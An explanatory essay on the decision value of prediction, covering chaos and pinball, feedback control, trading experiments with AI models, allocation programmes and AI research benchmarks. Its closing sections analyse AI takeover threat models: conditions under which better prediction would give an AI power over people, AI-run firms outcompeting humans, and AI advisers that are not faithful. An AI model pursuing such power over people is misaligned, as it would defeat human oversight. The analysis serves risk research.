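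The value of a longer forecast depends on how much time people need to act, so a logarithmic gain in forecast time may not bring a logarithmic gain in decision value. If a city needs six days to evacuate, extending a reliable forecast from three days to five may save nobody, while extending it to six could save thousands of lives. Some things also remain predictable beyond the forecast horizon. Nobody can forecast the temperature on a given day next July, but the average and usual range for that day are well known. Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems even these statistics change unpredictably.

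### Heninger's pinball argument

Jeffrey Heninger, then writing for the research group AI Impacts, argued that chaos limits what any intelligence can achieve. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round disks on a frictionless table. Each disk has radius *R* = 2 cm, and the gaps between the disks are at least *L* = 5 cm wide. The player tries to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

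Suppose the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of the predicted point, by a distance *d*. Because the disk is curved, its surface there is tilted by at least *d*/*R* relative to the predicted point. Reflection doubles this angle, so by the time the ball has travelled to the next disk, it is off course by at least

$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d$$

The error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error the width of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from setting up the ball much more precisely than an atom's width.

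A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it with atomic precision, which is a million times finer, would let the player predict fewer than nine more. Heninger concludes that a player can't plan a consistently good strategy without prediction, so skill has a limit that no amount of thinking can raise.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to distinguish kinds of limits. People already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. Computers have far surpassed people at chess. Neither people nor machines can plan a pinball game beyond a few bounces. AI Impacts accepts that intelligence still gives some advantage in chaotic settings.

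### Staying out of the chaos

Heninger's calculation is sound, but it doesn't establish a limit on pinball scores. Heninger acknowledges that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and brings it back, and repeat. They rarely need to predict what happens among the disks. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reviewer quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

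The same discussion gives a simpler example, in which one action leads to total chaos and another earns the largest possible reward. An agent should always take the second action, so even a perfect forecast of the chaos would not improve its decision.

This reply works only when a predictable route to the goal exists. In Heninger's simplified game, bouncing among the disks is the goal, so there is no ramp to aim for. Designers can also close off the safe routes. Heninger suspects that real machines release extra balls after repeated ramp shots because the game would otherwise be boring.

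*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning, which plainly works. It argues that the question is how much predictable structure people have yet to find, and that there is no good reason to assume little remains. But this doesn't show that much remains, and the amount may differ greatly between subjects.

### Correcting course instead of predicting

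An agent that can act repeatedly may not need a long forecast. Suppose a pinball player could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge the ball back on course between bounces. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the player would then correct it. The player could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely with a millionth of the precision needed to predict 12 bounces.

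The player needs less precision if they can intervene more often. With measurements accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error reaches 1.25 cm after three bounces and more than 6 cm after four. A player who can touch the ball only every fourth bounce would benefit from better measurements, while one who can correct it after every bounce would gain almost nothing from them.

A commenter in the pinball discussion points out that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is so unstable that it would escape within milliseconds, but fast and fairly simple controllers can hold it in place. Vibrating an upside-down pendulum's pivot quickly enough will keep the pendulum upright without any forecast.

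A single push to a chaotic system has a predictable effect only if it is larger than the uncertainty about the system's state. This is a problem for the stronger claim, made by some people, that chaos makes a system easier to control because tiny pushes have large effects. In the pinball example, a push of 0.16 mm moves the ball 2 cm three bounces later, and a push the width of an atom does the same after 12. But a player who knows the ball's position only to a tenth of a millimetre, a million times the width of an atom, can't tell which way to make the smaller push, because the bounces amplify the error in the player's estimate as much as they amplify the push.

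Commenters on LessWrong raised related limits in response to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Steering a system requires knowing its current state and how it changes, and stops working if the agent loses contact with the system. Other agents with faster feedback can also undo a small push before its effect grows, or randomise their choices so that nobody can direct a push towards a chosen outcome.

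### How far feedback can replace foresight

In *Prediction* (2018, published in a journal in 2021), economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied this trade-off for an agent that can adapt to its surroundings but can't influence them. In their model, the agent might be a firm that adjusts its output every month as prices change. The firm loses money when its output is wrong for the current price and when it changes its output, and large changes cost disproportionately more. Every month, it receives new forecasts for all future months.

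The firm's best choice is a weighted average of its current output and the outputs that would suit the prices it expects in each month. Suppose adjustment is so expensive that the firm follows less than 10% of the variation in prices. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an adjustment cost of 3 in the model's units, the weights are as follows:

| What the firm takes into account | Weight |
|---|---|
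| Its current output | 58% |
| The best output for this month | 19% |
| The best output for next month | 11% |
| The best output for the month after | 6% |
| The best output ten months from now | 0.05% |

Millner and Heyen then asked how the firm would divide a fixed total amount of forecast accuracy among the months ahead. The firm would put most of the accuracy into the next one to four months and very little beyond ten, even with very high adjustment costs. A mistaken forecast for next year does little harm if the firm will receive a better one before it has to act.

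The result depends on being able to adjust. Millner and Heyen exclude decisions like planting a crop, which the farmer can't change for a season. Their model also leaves out bankruptcy and other irreversible losses, which an agent would need to foresee before they became unavoidable.

Feedback can also fail when an agent doesn't know whether it is making progress. In Alrasheed and colleagues' experiments with distant goals, a robot succeeded 23% of the time when it carried out a plan from imagination alone, and only 30% when it looked again and replanned along the way. Success rose to 47% when the robot imagined all the way to the goal. Nearby intermediate targets from an expert's demonstration helped more than looking again did, raising success to 76%.

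An agent may lack the power to make useful corrections to large systems such as the weather. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather a little, such as by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their efforts daily as new errors grew. Controlling the damage is usually cheaper. A government can discourage building on exposed coasts using only the base rate of hurricanes, then use forecasts a few days ahead to decide when to evacuate.

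Heninger's argument applies best to an agent that can act on a chaotic system only once. AI Impacts gives the example of a confined AI whose remark slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation, setting off a long chain of events that ends in human extinction. No agent could predict such a chain from the remark. But an agent that stayed in contact with people could plan a few steps at a time, and would need to foresee only what might happen before its next chance to act.

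## When something other than prediction limits the decision

An agent can foresee everything it needs to before its next chance to act and still decide badly. It also has to choose how much to risk, know which outcomes it wants, and have an action that works and the resources to carry it out. A forecaster who advises someone else also has to get them to listen. If any of these is missing, a better forecast may add little or nothing. An autonomous AI agent shares only some of these limits with people.

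### Deciding how much to risk

*When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes an experiment in which people bet on markets with advance knowledge of the news. In November 2023, Elm Wealth, an investment firm, gave 118 young adults trained in finance $50 each and showed them Wall Street Journal front pages from 15 past days, with market prices blacked out. After reading each page, the players could bet on American shares and government bonds at the prices from before the news broke. They could borrow to bet up to 50 times their money on each.

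The players gained 3.2% on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from breaking even. About 45% lost money and 16% went bust. Poor prediction was part of the problem, since they picked the right direction on only 51.5% of their trades. But they also bet without regard to their accuracy. They were right about bonds 56% of the time and about shares 48% of the time, yet they made 40% more trades in shares. On about 30% of the days they traded, they bet more than 20 times their money, so a 5% move against them could wipe them out.

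Five experienced traders played the same game, and all made money. They gained 130% on average, with a median of 60%. They picked the right direction 63% of the time, skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily when they were confident.

Elm Wealth attributes most of the difference to the size of the bets, but its calculations suggest prediction mattered a lot too. If the younger players had made the same predictions and always bet six times their money on shares and eight times on bonds, none would have gone bust, but their average gain would have risen only to 10%. The gap between the groups is also somewhat exaggerated, because the firm capped the younger players' payouts at double their stake. One in five reached the cap, while one of the experienced traders finished with 5.6 times the starting amount.

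In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, Bell, Haghani and White (2026) had AI models play the game with an imaginary $1 million, as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor. The standard versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all bet far too much. All four could explain how to use Kelly's rule to size bets on a biased coin, but they didn't apply the idea to shares and bonds.

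Stronger versions of three of the models then played ten times before and ten times after reading the firm's book about how much to invest:

| Model | Right direction, before and after | Average bet on shares, as a multiple of wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68%, then 65% | 5.2, then 1.7 | $3.34 million, then $1.37 million |
| GPT-5 | 63%, then 62% | 6.1, then 1.1 | $2.76 million, then $1.20 million |
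| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55%, then 58% | 14.6, then 3.3 | $0.53 million, then $1.30 million |

Gemini lost 47% before it read the book and gained 30% afterward, with almost the same accuracy. Before it read the book, its daily returns averaged 8.3%, with a standard deviation of 53.3%. Wealth grows by roughly the average return minus half the variance, which here is 0.083 − 0.533²/2, or about −6% a day.

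Claude and ChatGPT ended with less money after reading the book, but they also took much less risk. Bell and colleagues judge bets by whether the standard deviation of returns equals the average return per unit of risk divided by the investor's risk aversion. For an investor with a typical risk aversion of 2 to 4, Claude's bets were about right before it read the book and too cautious afterwards.

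The models may have predicted well partly because they had memorized what markets did on those days, all between 2008 and 2022. The experimenters told them not to use market data and checked most of their written reasoning, but that can't rule out memorization. The results on bet size are more trustworthy, since memorizing the outcomes should have helped the models avoid losing money.

Poor bet sizing therefore limits AI agents too, at least when they trade. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that eight AI systems in a contest traded American technology shares too often and lost about a third of their money overall, although the results don't separate bad sizing from bad prediction. Sizing should be easier to fix in an AI agent than in a person, because a developer can use a formula to set the size of every bet. But the formula needs a good estimate of the agent's edge, and getting one can take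 hundreds of resolved forecasts.

### Knowing what one wants

The calculations of decision value so far assume that the agent knows what each outcome is worth to it. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call working this out "judgment". They argue that prediction and judgment are usually complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

Suppose the photographer is considering a trip to a new place, where sun and mist are equally likely. The photographer hasn't worked out whether pictures taken there in sun would be any good, or pictures taken in mist. For each kind of weather, the trip is equally likely to be worth 20 or −30, independently of the other. Here is the average payoff with and without a perfect weather forecast:

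| | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer doesn't know what the pictures are worth | 0 | 0 |
| Photographer knows what the pictures are worth | 5 | 10 |

Without judgment, the photographer doesn't know what they want. The trip then has an expected payoff of −5 in either kind of weather, so they stay at home whatever the forecast, and the forecast is worth nothing. With judgment but no forecast, the photographer travels only if both kinds of picture are good, which happens a quarter of the time. With both judgment and a forecast, they can also travel when only one kind is good and the forecast weather suits it, which makes the forecast worth 5.

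A change in goals can also change how much accuracy is worth buying. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) uses survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a programme that gives $100 to households it predicts are poor. The programme can spend more on payments or on surveys, which cost $13 per household and improve its predictions.

If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, a typical programme that has surveyed 20% of households and pays 5% of them already has the right balance between surveys and payments. The programme should move money from payments to surveys if the goal is instead to do the most good by a standard formula that gives more weight to money received by poorer people. With the setting the researchers used, a small payment is worth eight times as much to a household with half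 the income, so finding the very poorest matters much more.

An AI agent that works for other people shares this limit because it has to learn what they want. The trading models were told they were playing for a typical wealthy investor, but most of them bet less cautiously than such an investor would want. An agent with a precisely defined goal, such as winning at chess, doesn't have this problem.

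### Predicting what an action would change

A college that knows which students will drop out may still not know how to keep them. Some need financial aid so that they can work fewer hours, while others need tutoring. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that even a perfect forecast of the outcome can be a poor guide to action.

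Suppose students stay only if they have enough time to study and know enough mathematics. In a group of 100, 16 lack only time, 16 lack only mathematics, 4 lack both and 64 lack neither. The college can give each student aid or tutoring, but not both. Keeping a student is worth 10, and either kind of help costs 3. The table shows the best the college can do if it learns one fact about each student:

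| What the college learns | Students helped | Students who stay as a result | Benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the student will drop out | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Whether the student lacks time | 20 | 16 | 100 |
| Whether the student lacks only mathematics | 16 | 16 | 112 |

With a perfect dropout forecast, the college knows which 36 students need help but not what kind of help they need. If it tutors them all, it wastes the tutoring on 20. Asking about time misses 16 of the 36 future dropouts, but it is worth almost twice as much as the perfect forecast because it identifies a group that mostly needs the same thing. If help cost 5 instead of 3, the perfect forecast would be worth nothing, while asking about time would still be worth 60.

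Liu and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are either good or bad, a perfect outcome forecast is the most useful single fact at every cost of help only if one action always produces the good outcome. But a forecast can still be very useful when another fact is more useful. If the college already knows who lacks time, it can use a perfect dropout forecast to identify which of the other students need tutoring. Adding the forecast raises the total benefit from 100 to 212, close to the 224 from the best possible pair of facts.

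The college in this example knows what aid and tutoring do, but real organisations often have to run experiments to find out. In two trials with more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York, researchers randomly chose which students got extra reminders to renew their financial aid applications. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports that the reminders raised the share who applied early from 37% to 43% in the first year.

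Athey and colleagues found that the university's reminders worked better on students who were already fairly likely to apply than on those least likely to apply. If the university could remind only some students, choosing the least likely would therefore do very badly. Choosing half the students with the researchers' preferred method could achieve about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for choosing half at random. Prediction was still useful, because that method combined predictions of who would apply anyway with experimental data on who responded to reminders.

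Wisconsin's schools had accurate predictions without that knowledge. From 2012, the state gave schools a score for each student's risk of failing to graduate on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that 97% of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk. They also compared students just above and just below the cut-off between risk categories. A higher-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating by 5%, but the true effect could be anywhere from −2% to 12%.

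One possible reason is that schools didn't know how to help the students they identified. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. Individual scores may also have been unnecessary. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have targeted help just as well using only information about schools and districts, since five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts.

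A prediction can also be accurate because it causes the harm it predicts. Suppose teachers give up on any student whose forecast chance of graduating is below 50%. A student they give up on has a 30% chance of graduating, and one they support has an 80% chance. Forecasts of 30% and 80% would then both be perfectly calibrated, but only the 80% forecast is good for the student. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, even when the predictions influence them, but that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

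AI agents also need an effective action to take and need to know what it would do. Forecasting what will happen anyway provides neither. AI systems have also done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. An agent can learn what its actions do by trying them, which is quick and easy when it is testing changes to a computer program. An agent advising a school would still have to wait years to see which students graduate.

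### Helping more people instead

When a programme can help only some of the people who need it, it can improve its predictions or help more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two options using the prediction-access ratio:

$$\text{Prediction-access ratio} = \frac{\text{Gain from a small increase in access}}{\text{Gain from a small improvement in prediction}}$$

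If the ratio is 5, helping more people is the better use of money unless it costs more than five times as much as improving the prediction. In a simple model where the benefits of help follow a bell curve, the ratio is roughly the square root of the share of variance that the predictor explains, divided by the share of people the programme can help. For example, if the predictor explains 4% of the variance and the programme can help 2% of people, the ratio is about √0.04/0.02, or 10.

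Some programmes aim to find the people who are worst off, instead of those who would benefit most. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, give a formula for the share of these people that a programme will find. Suppose it wants to find the worst-off fifth of the population:

| | Share of population screened | Variance explained by predictions | Share of the worst-off found |
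|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| More screening | 30% | 25% | 58% |
| Better predictions | 20% | 35% | 49% |

A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people screened reaches another 14% of the worst-off, while the same increase in the share of variance explained reaches another 5% to 6%. The prediction-access ratio, which is the first gain divided by the second, is therefore about 2.5.

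The researchers tested these ideas on records of German jobseekers, about 15% of whom stayed unemployed for more than a year. Their model explained 15% of the variance in how long people were unemployed, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. Using the model, the employment service would find 28% of the long-term unemployed if it screened about 10% of jobseekers, and 56% if it screened about 25%. Even with a perfect model, screening 10% would find only two-thirds of them, because about 15 of every 100 jobseekers would be long-term unemployed and only 10 could be screened.

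A much simpler model that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1–8% fewer of the people at risk. The employment service might do better to use the simple model and spend the savings on screening more people.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that improving a predictor has the largest effect when it explains almost none or almost all of the variance in outcomes. Without any predictions, the programme has no basis for choosing one person over another, so even a weak predictor can change whom it chooses. The number of people it finds initially rises in proportion to the correlation between predictions and outcomes, and explaining just 1% of the variance raises that correlation from 0 to 0.1.

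Choosing well among groups may also not require better predictions. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) reports that extremely coarse estimates of how much each group would benefit can be enough to allocate help nearly as well as possible.

These results assume that extra help rarely does harm. Vaccines and tutoring mostly fit this assumption, but Perdomo warns that invasive medical tests may not. Testing more people can injure those who didn't need the test, so accuracy also matters for deciding whom not to test.

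An AI agent may not be limited by capacity when the work is digital. If it can easily run more copies of itself, it can check every file in a program for a fault instead of predicting which one contains it. But copies still require computing power, and they don't provide tutors, vaccines or money. For work that depends on those, an AI agent faces the same choice between accuracy and access as a government.

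### Forecasts that nobody acts on

In 2026, members of the effective altruism movement argued about whether forecasting had changed any important decisions. A former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, urged the movement to stop funding forecasting.

The critic estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Over a similar period, the movement had funded work that moved hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and saved about 200,000 people from malaria. The critic could find no comparable case where a forecast had demonstrably improved an important decision. The critic argued that forecasting, like cryptocurrency, is a tool without a problem to solve, and that people mistake it for useful work because it is an enjoyable game.

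The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute shared some of these concerns but thought the work had been more useful than the critic allowed. He said the work had informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models and that the institute had advised senior American national security officials, although most details were confidential. He also thought it fairer to compare the institute with think tanks, whose influence is similarly spread out and hard to measure, than with charities that can count the lives they save.

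In one of his public examples, forecasters in one of the institute's tournaments expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing tests of AI ability within a few years. They also thought this progress would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. A large funder told the institute that these findings had contributed to its decision to pay for better tests.

This example shows that forecasts influenced a decision, but their decision value also depends on what the funder would have done without them and whether the new tests were a better use of the money. Neither side addresses either question. The critic is right that there is little public evidence for the amount spent. But that doesn't show the forecasts had no value, because important policy decisions are rare and often secret.

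Influential forecasts can also do harm. One participant in the debate argued that superforecasters had badly underestimated the danger from AI, and that companies that listened to them might have adopted weaker safety policies as a result. The institute's chief executive acknowledged that both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress.

Even good forecasts may not answer a decision-maker's question. A company usually wants to know whether it should do something, while forecasters often estimate whether some event will happen. Investors in a company that two rivals want to buy may care less about which rival wins than about how the sale will affect their shares. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that decision-makers might also ignore predictions that conflict with their preferences.

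An AI agent that acts on its own forecasts avoids much of this problem. It can choose questions relevant to its decision, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone to believe the answers. Unlike people who learn by trial whether to follow a forecast, it can start using a good one immediately. But it may still fail to use the information it has, as the trading models did when they explained how to size a bet and then bet too much.

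The agent also needs permission to act. If it predicts a flood but only an engineer can open the floodgates, it has to convince the engineer, as a human forecaster would. A more accurate forecast may help it do that.

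## What this means for arguments about AI risk

For better prediction to give an AI system power over people, several things have to be true:

1. The AI predicts something better than the people and AI systems it competes with.
2. The better forecasts lead it to choose better actions.
3. It has actions that work and the resources to take them.
4. The gains repeat or build on one another.
5. Its competitors can't offset those gains.

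Better prediction would give an AI much power only if it applied to outcomes the AI could also affect. An AI might forecast elections very well without being able to affect them, and run a factory without predicting breakdowns any better than an engineer does. Neither ability would give it much power.

Better forecasts also add less value if the AI makes few decisions, if they improve few of those decisions, if each improvement earns little, or if competitors take most of the gain. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, and better forecasts improve 1% of them by $20 each. The AI gains $2,000 a day, but if competitors with similar forecasts take 90% of that, it keeps only $200.

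### How well the steps hold

AI systems already lead in some kinds of prediction, such as weather forecasts several days ahead. But on tournament questions about world events, the best systems were about level with superforecasters in 2026, and few beat market prices. Predicting better than unaided people also wouldn't be enough to give an AI an advantage over competitors who can use a similar AI.

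Better forecasts change actions only when decisions are close calls. Anyone who expects the returns to prediction to be large, or small, therefore needs to say which decisions are close calls. A general claim about how accurate AI will become doesn't settle how large the returns will be.

In medicine, a lack of effective actions can limit the gains from better prediction. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, note that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If discovery took two years and trials took eight, instant discovery would shorten the whole process by only a fifth. Better prediction could also help with the trials. If one drug in five passed instead of one in ten, a company would need half as many trials per success, though each would take as long as before. Kapoor and colleagues start from such bottlenecks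 and ask whether computer simulations or new rules could make drug testing faster.

Gains accumulate only if the agent can reinvest them. A trader can reinvest profits until the market runs out of mispriced contracts. An AI that improves AI research could reinvest its gains in building a better successor, which is why research gets so much attention in arguments about AI risk.

Competitors can offset an advantage in prediction by randomising, by keeping a safe option or by using AI themselves. The best-known argument that better prediction brings small returns depends heavily on how well competitors could defend themselves with AI.

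### The case for small returns

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, written when GPT-3 was still a leading language model, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that an AI able to pursue goals over years would defeat people who have AI tools of their own. They accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build such an AI. They also accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering, hacking and parts of science.

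Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term work, such as designing a bridge, from long-term work, such as leading a country. People can judge a bridge design before anyone builds it, but can't judge a national strategy with confidence until they have tried it. Barak and Edelman argue that an AI could take control only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful in several key fields than AIs without them. Otherwise, people could get nearly all the benefits of AI from short-term systems and use those systems to defend themselves.

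Some researchers expect an AI that pursues long-term goals to have only a small advantage, because forecasts become less accurate further into the future. At short range, a sophisticated model can beat a simple rule by a wide margin. Further ahead, the forecasts from both end up near the base rate, so extra intelligence adds little.

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The human's advisers can simulate the effects of a decision and explain how it would improve something measurable, such as market share. The AI chief executive might choose a strategy so complex that nobody could explain why it was good, like a chess sacrifice whose benefit appears only after many branching replies, and the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work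 outside games, and consider the real world too unpredictable for them.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

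This is weak evidence about AI. Companies choose leaders for many qualities, and clever people may prefer other jobs. The executives' scores also rose with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest companies to 0.85 at the largest. Differences between people can't show what a system far outside the human range would achieve.

The comparison between the two companies is more useful because it shows what an AI gains over people who also have AI. If both companies can get the same forecasts, the company run by AI has no advantage in prediction, but it could still win by acting faster. Suppose the damage from a mistake doubles every day until somebody corrects it. A company that takes five days to respond suffers 16 times as much damage as one that takes a day. A short forecast is often enough for an agent that can correct its course, so the AI chief executive can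 benefit from acting faster without a detailed ten-year plan.

The thought experiment also assumes that the AI engineers and advisers work faithfully for the human. Barak and Edelman expect this because they think developers can build powerful systems with only short-term goals. If those systems were unreliable, the human company would lose much of its defence, even if no one could predict much about the next decade.

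One commenter on the essay objects that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman have to rule out all of them. That is true, but the AI would also have to recognise the strategy beforehand, because a working strategy is of little use if the AI can't distinguish it from thousands that would fail.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) makes a related argument, based on a chess experiment, that machines with vastly more computing power may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. In the experiment, the program Stockfish chose moves in 100 positions with different amounts of search. Searching 128 times as many positions, about a billion instead of eight million, made it no more likely to choose one of the best three moves found by a much longer search.

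*AI as Normal Technology* reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that trained people are close to the best possible performance at forecasting geopolitical events and at persuading people to act against their own interests. They use these predictions to support their wider view that AI is unlikely to far outperform people at most real-world tasks. If they are right about both skills, an AI could not defeat human opposition simply by forecasting events better or by persuading people not to resist.

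But a ceiling on accuracy can still leave room for large gains in decision value, since a forecaster only 8% more skilful than the market can give some users a quarter of the value of perfect information. The prediction is also about elections and similar events, so it is weak evidence about finding faults in software, where an AI can check its guesses in seconds. And an AI that is no more accurate than people can still be far cheaper. Astral Codex Ten describes paying $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. Improving a decision by $50 would justify buying that forecast, but not hiring a team of superforecasters.

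In a more recent argument, Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can easily verify success and open-ended tasks where it can't. This argument doesn't depend on a forecasting ceiling. If they are right, progress on benchmarks will overstate progress on the decisions that bring power, because most benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks. They also want society to become more resilient instead of relying only on making AI systems safe. Greater resilience would make it easier for people to offset an AI's advantage.

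### The case for large returns

The opposite argument relies mostly on small advantages that an AI can use many times. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* accepts this, though it argues that machines won't be vastly more intelligent. A program that predicts share prices five seconds ahead of its rivals can dominate trading, and a machine that is 3% better than an accountant can replace the accountant.

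The paper also estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games. Over 40 moves, such a player has an 87% chance of finding at least one better move. In the Stockfish experiment, each doubling of the search beyond about half a million positions changed the chosen move about 5% of the time. But many of these changes were probably between moves of similar quality, since the program's agreement with the longer search had stopped improving.

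An AI forecaster that bets on hundreds of markets a week already has an advantage of this kind, and copies of it can multiply that advantage if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 copies makes a decision with a 52% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, there is about an 89% chance that more than half will be right, compared with 52% if they all rely on the same forecast and make the same choice.

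The advantage should be largest where feedback is quick. An AI looking for a weakness in a computer system can try an idea, see what happens and try another. It needs to predict only which idea to test next, and a wrong guess may waste a few seconds. Barak and Edelman, like people who expect large returns, think AI will be strong at this kind of work. The two sides disagree about whether strength in short-term work would be enough to defeat people with similar tools.

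Better prediction can also bring large returns in rare decisions with very high stakes. Suppose an AI developer can pay $1 million for extra checks that would prevent a $1 billion disaster, so the checks are worth paying for when the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. Disasters follow 0.05% of releases. If the developer knows only this base rate, it never pays for the checks and loses an average of $500,000 per release.

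Now suppose a forecaster identifies the riskiest tenth of releases, which each have a 0.41% chance of disaster, compared with 0.01% for the rest. The developer checks only those releases, and its average expense falls to $190,000. The forecast provides 62% of the value of a perfect one, but its Brier skill is only 0.3%, so an evaluator looking at the Brier score would conclude that the forecaster knew almost nothing.

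The same calculation can help an attacker choose among unlikely but valuable targets. In both cases, the forecaster's skill is hard to verify. If disasters happen once in 2,000 releases on average, a developer would wait a very long time to find out whether the probabilities were right.

Small differences between low probabilities also matter to people trying to reduce the risk from AI. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, verified by monitoring data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. Whether a campaign for the treaty is worthwhile depends on how much it would raise that chance, which neither forecast shows. Raising it by one percentage point would justify the expense if the treaty were worth more than 100 times what the campaign costs.

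### What happens in AI research

Choosing experiments in AI research is largely a matter of prediction, because a researcher with limited computing power wants to run the ones most likely to work. Suppose there is enough computing power for ten experiments and each idea has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 65%. If better judgment raises the success rate to 20% per idea, that chance rises to 89%. Reaching 89% with the original ideas would take about 21 experiments, so the better judgment has the same effect as slightly more than doubling the computing power.

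Researchers call this judgment research taste. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure it, describes it as a multiplier on computing efficiency. It quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, which argues that because computing hardware is limited, AI research would soon hit sharply diminishing returns unless the choice of experiments improved.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. In each of eight tasks, the model proposed experiments and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them, so the model's programming ability mattered less. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100, an AI processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

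The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. It refused to do one of the eight tasks, but scoring the experts on the same seven hardly changed the result. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the human experts' attempts.

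The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of the computing time used, have doubled only about every 15 months. The choice of unit explains some of the difference. If doubling the computing time raises a score by 5%, a model that scores 5% higher than another for any given computing time can match the other's score in half the time.

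Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in the same series of experiments. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, and no method could get below about 0.21 because of random variation in training and scoring. Models had closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, but their average error was falling by only 0.05 a year.

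The models' efficiency rose much faster than the accuracy of their predictions. This may be because choosing an experiment requires ranking the options, not predicting their exact scores. A model that overestimates every experiment's score by ten points can still pick the best one. The models may also have become better at designing experiments or learning from them, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

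The tests may have favoured the models because the tasks gave quick, reliable scores, which real research often doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. However, the experts it was compared with had been able to see their scores, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

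None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new invention, and neither did any of the human submissions, so this doesn't show that the experts were more original. The benchmark gave everyone a problem to solve and didn't test whether they could choose a good one.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that required more originality. The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each, 75 times the TasteVal budget, to invent a training method, then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no improvement.

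Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still fell short of it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. Predicting that a method will work is of limited use to an agent that can't implement it.

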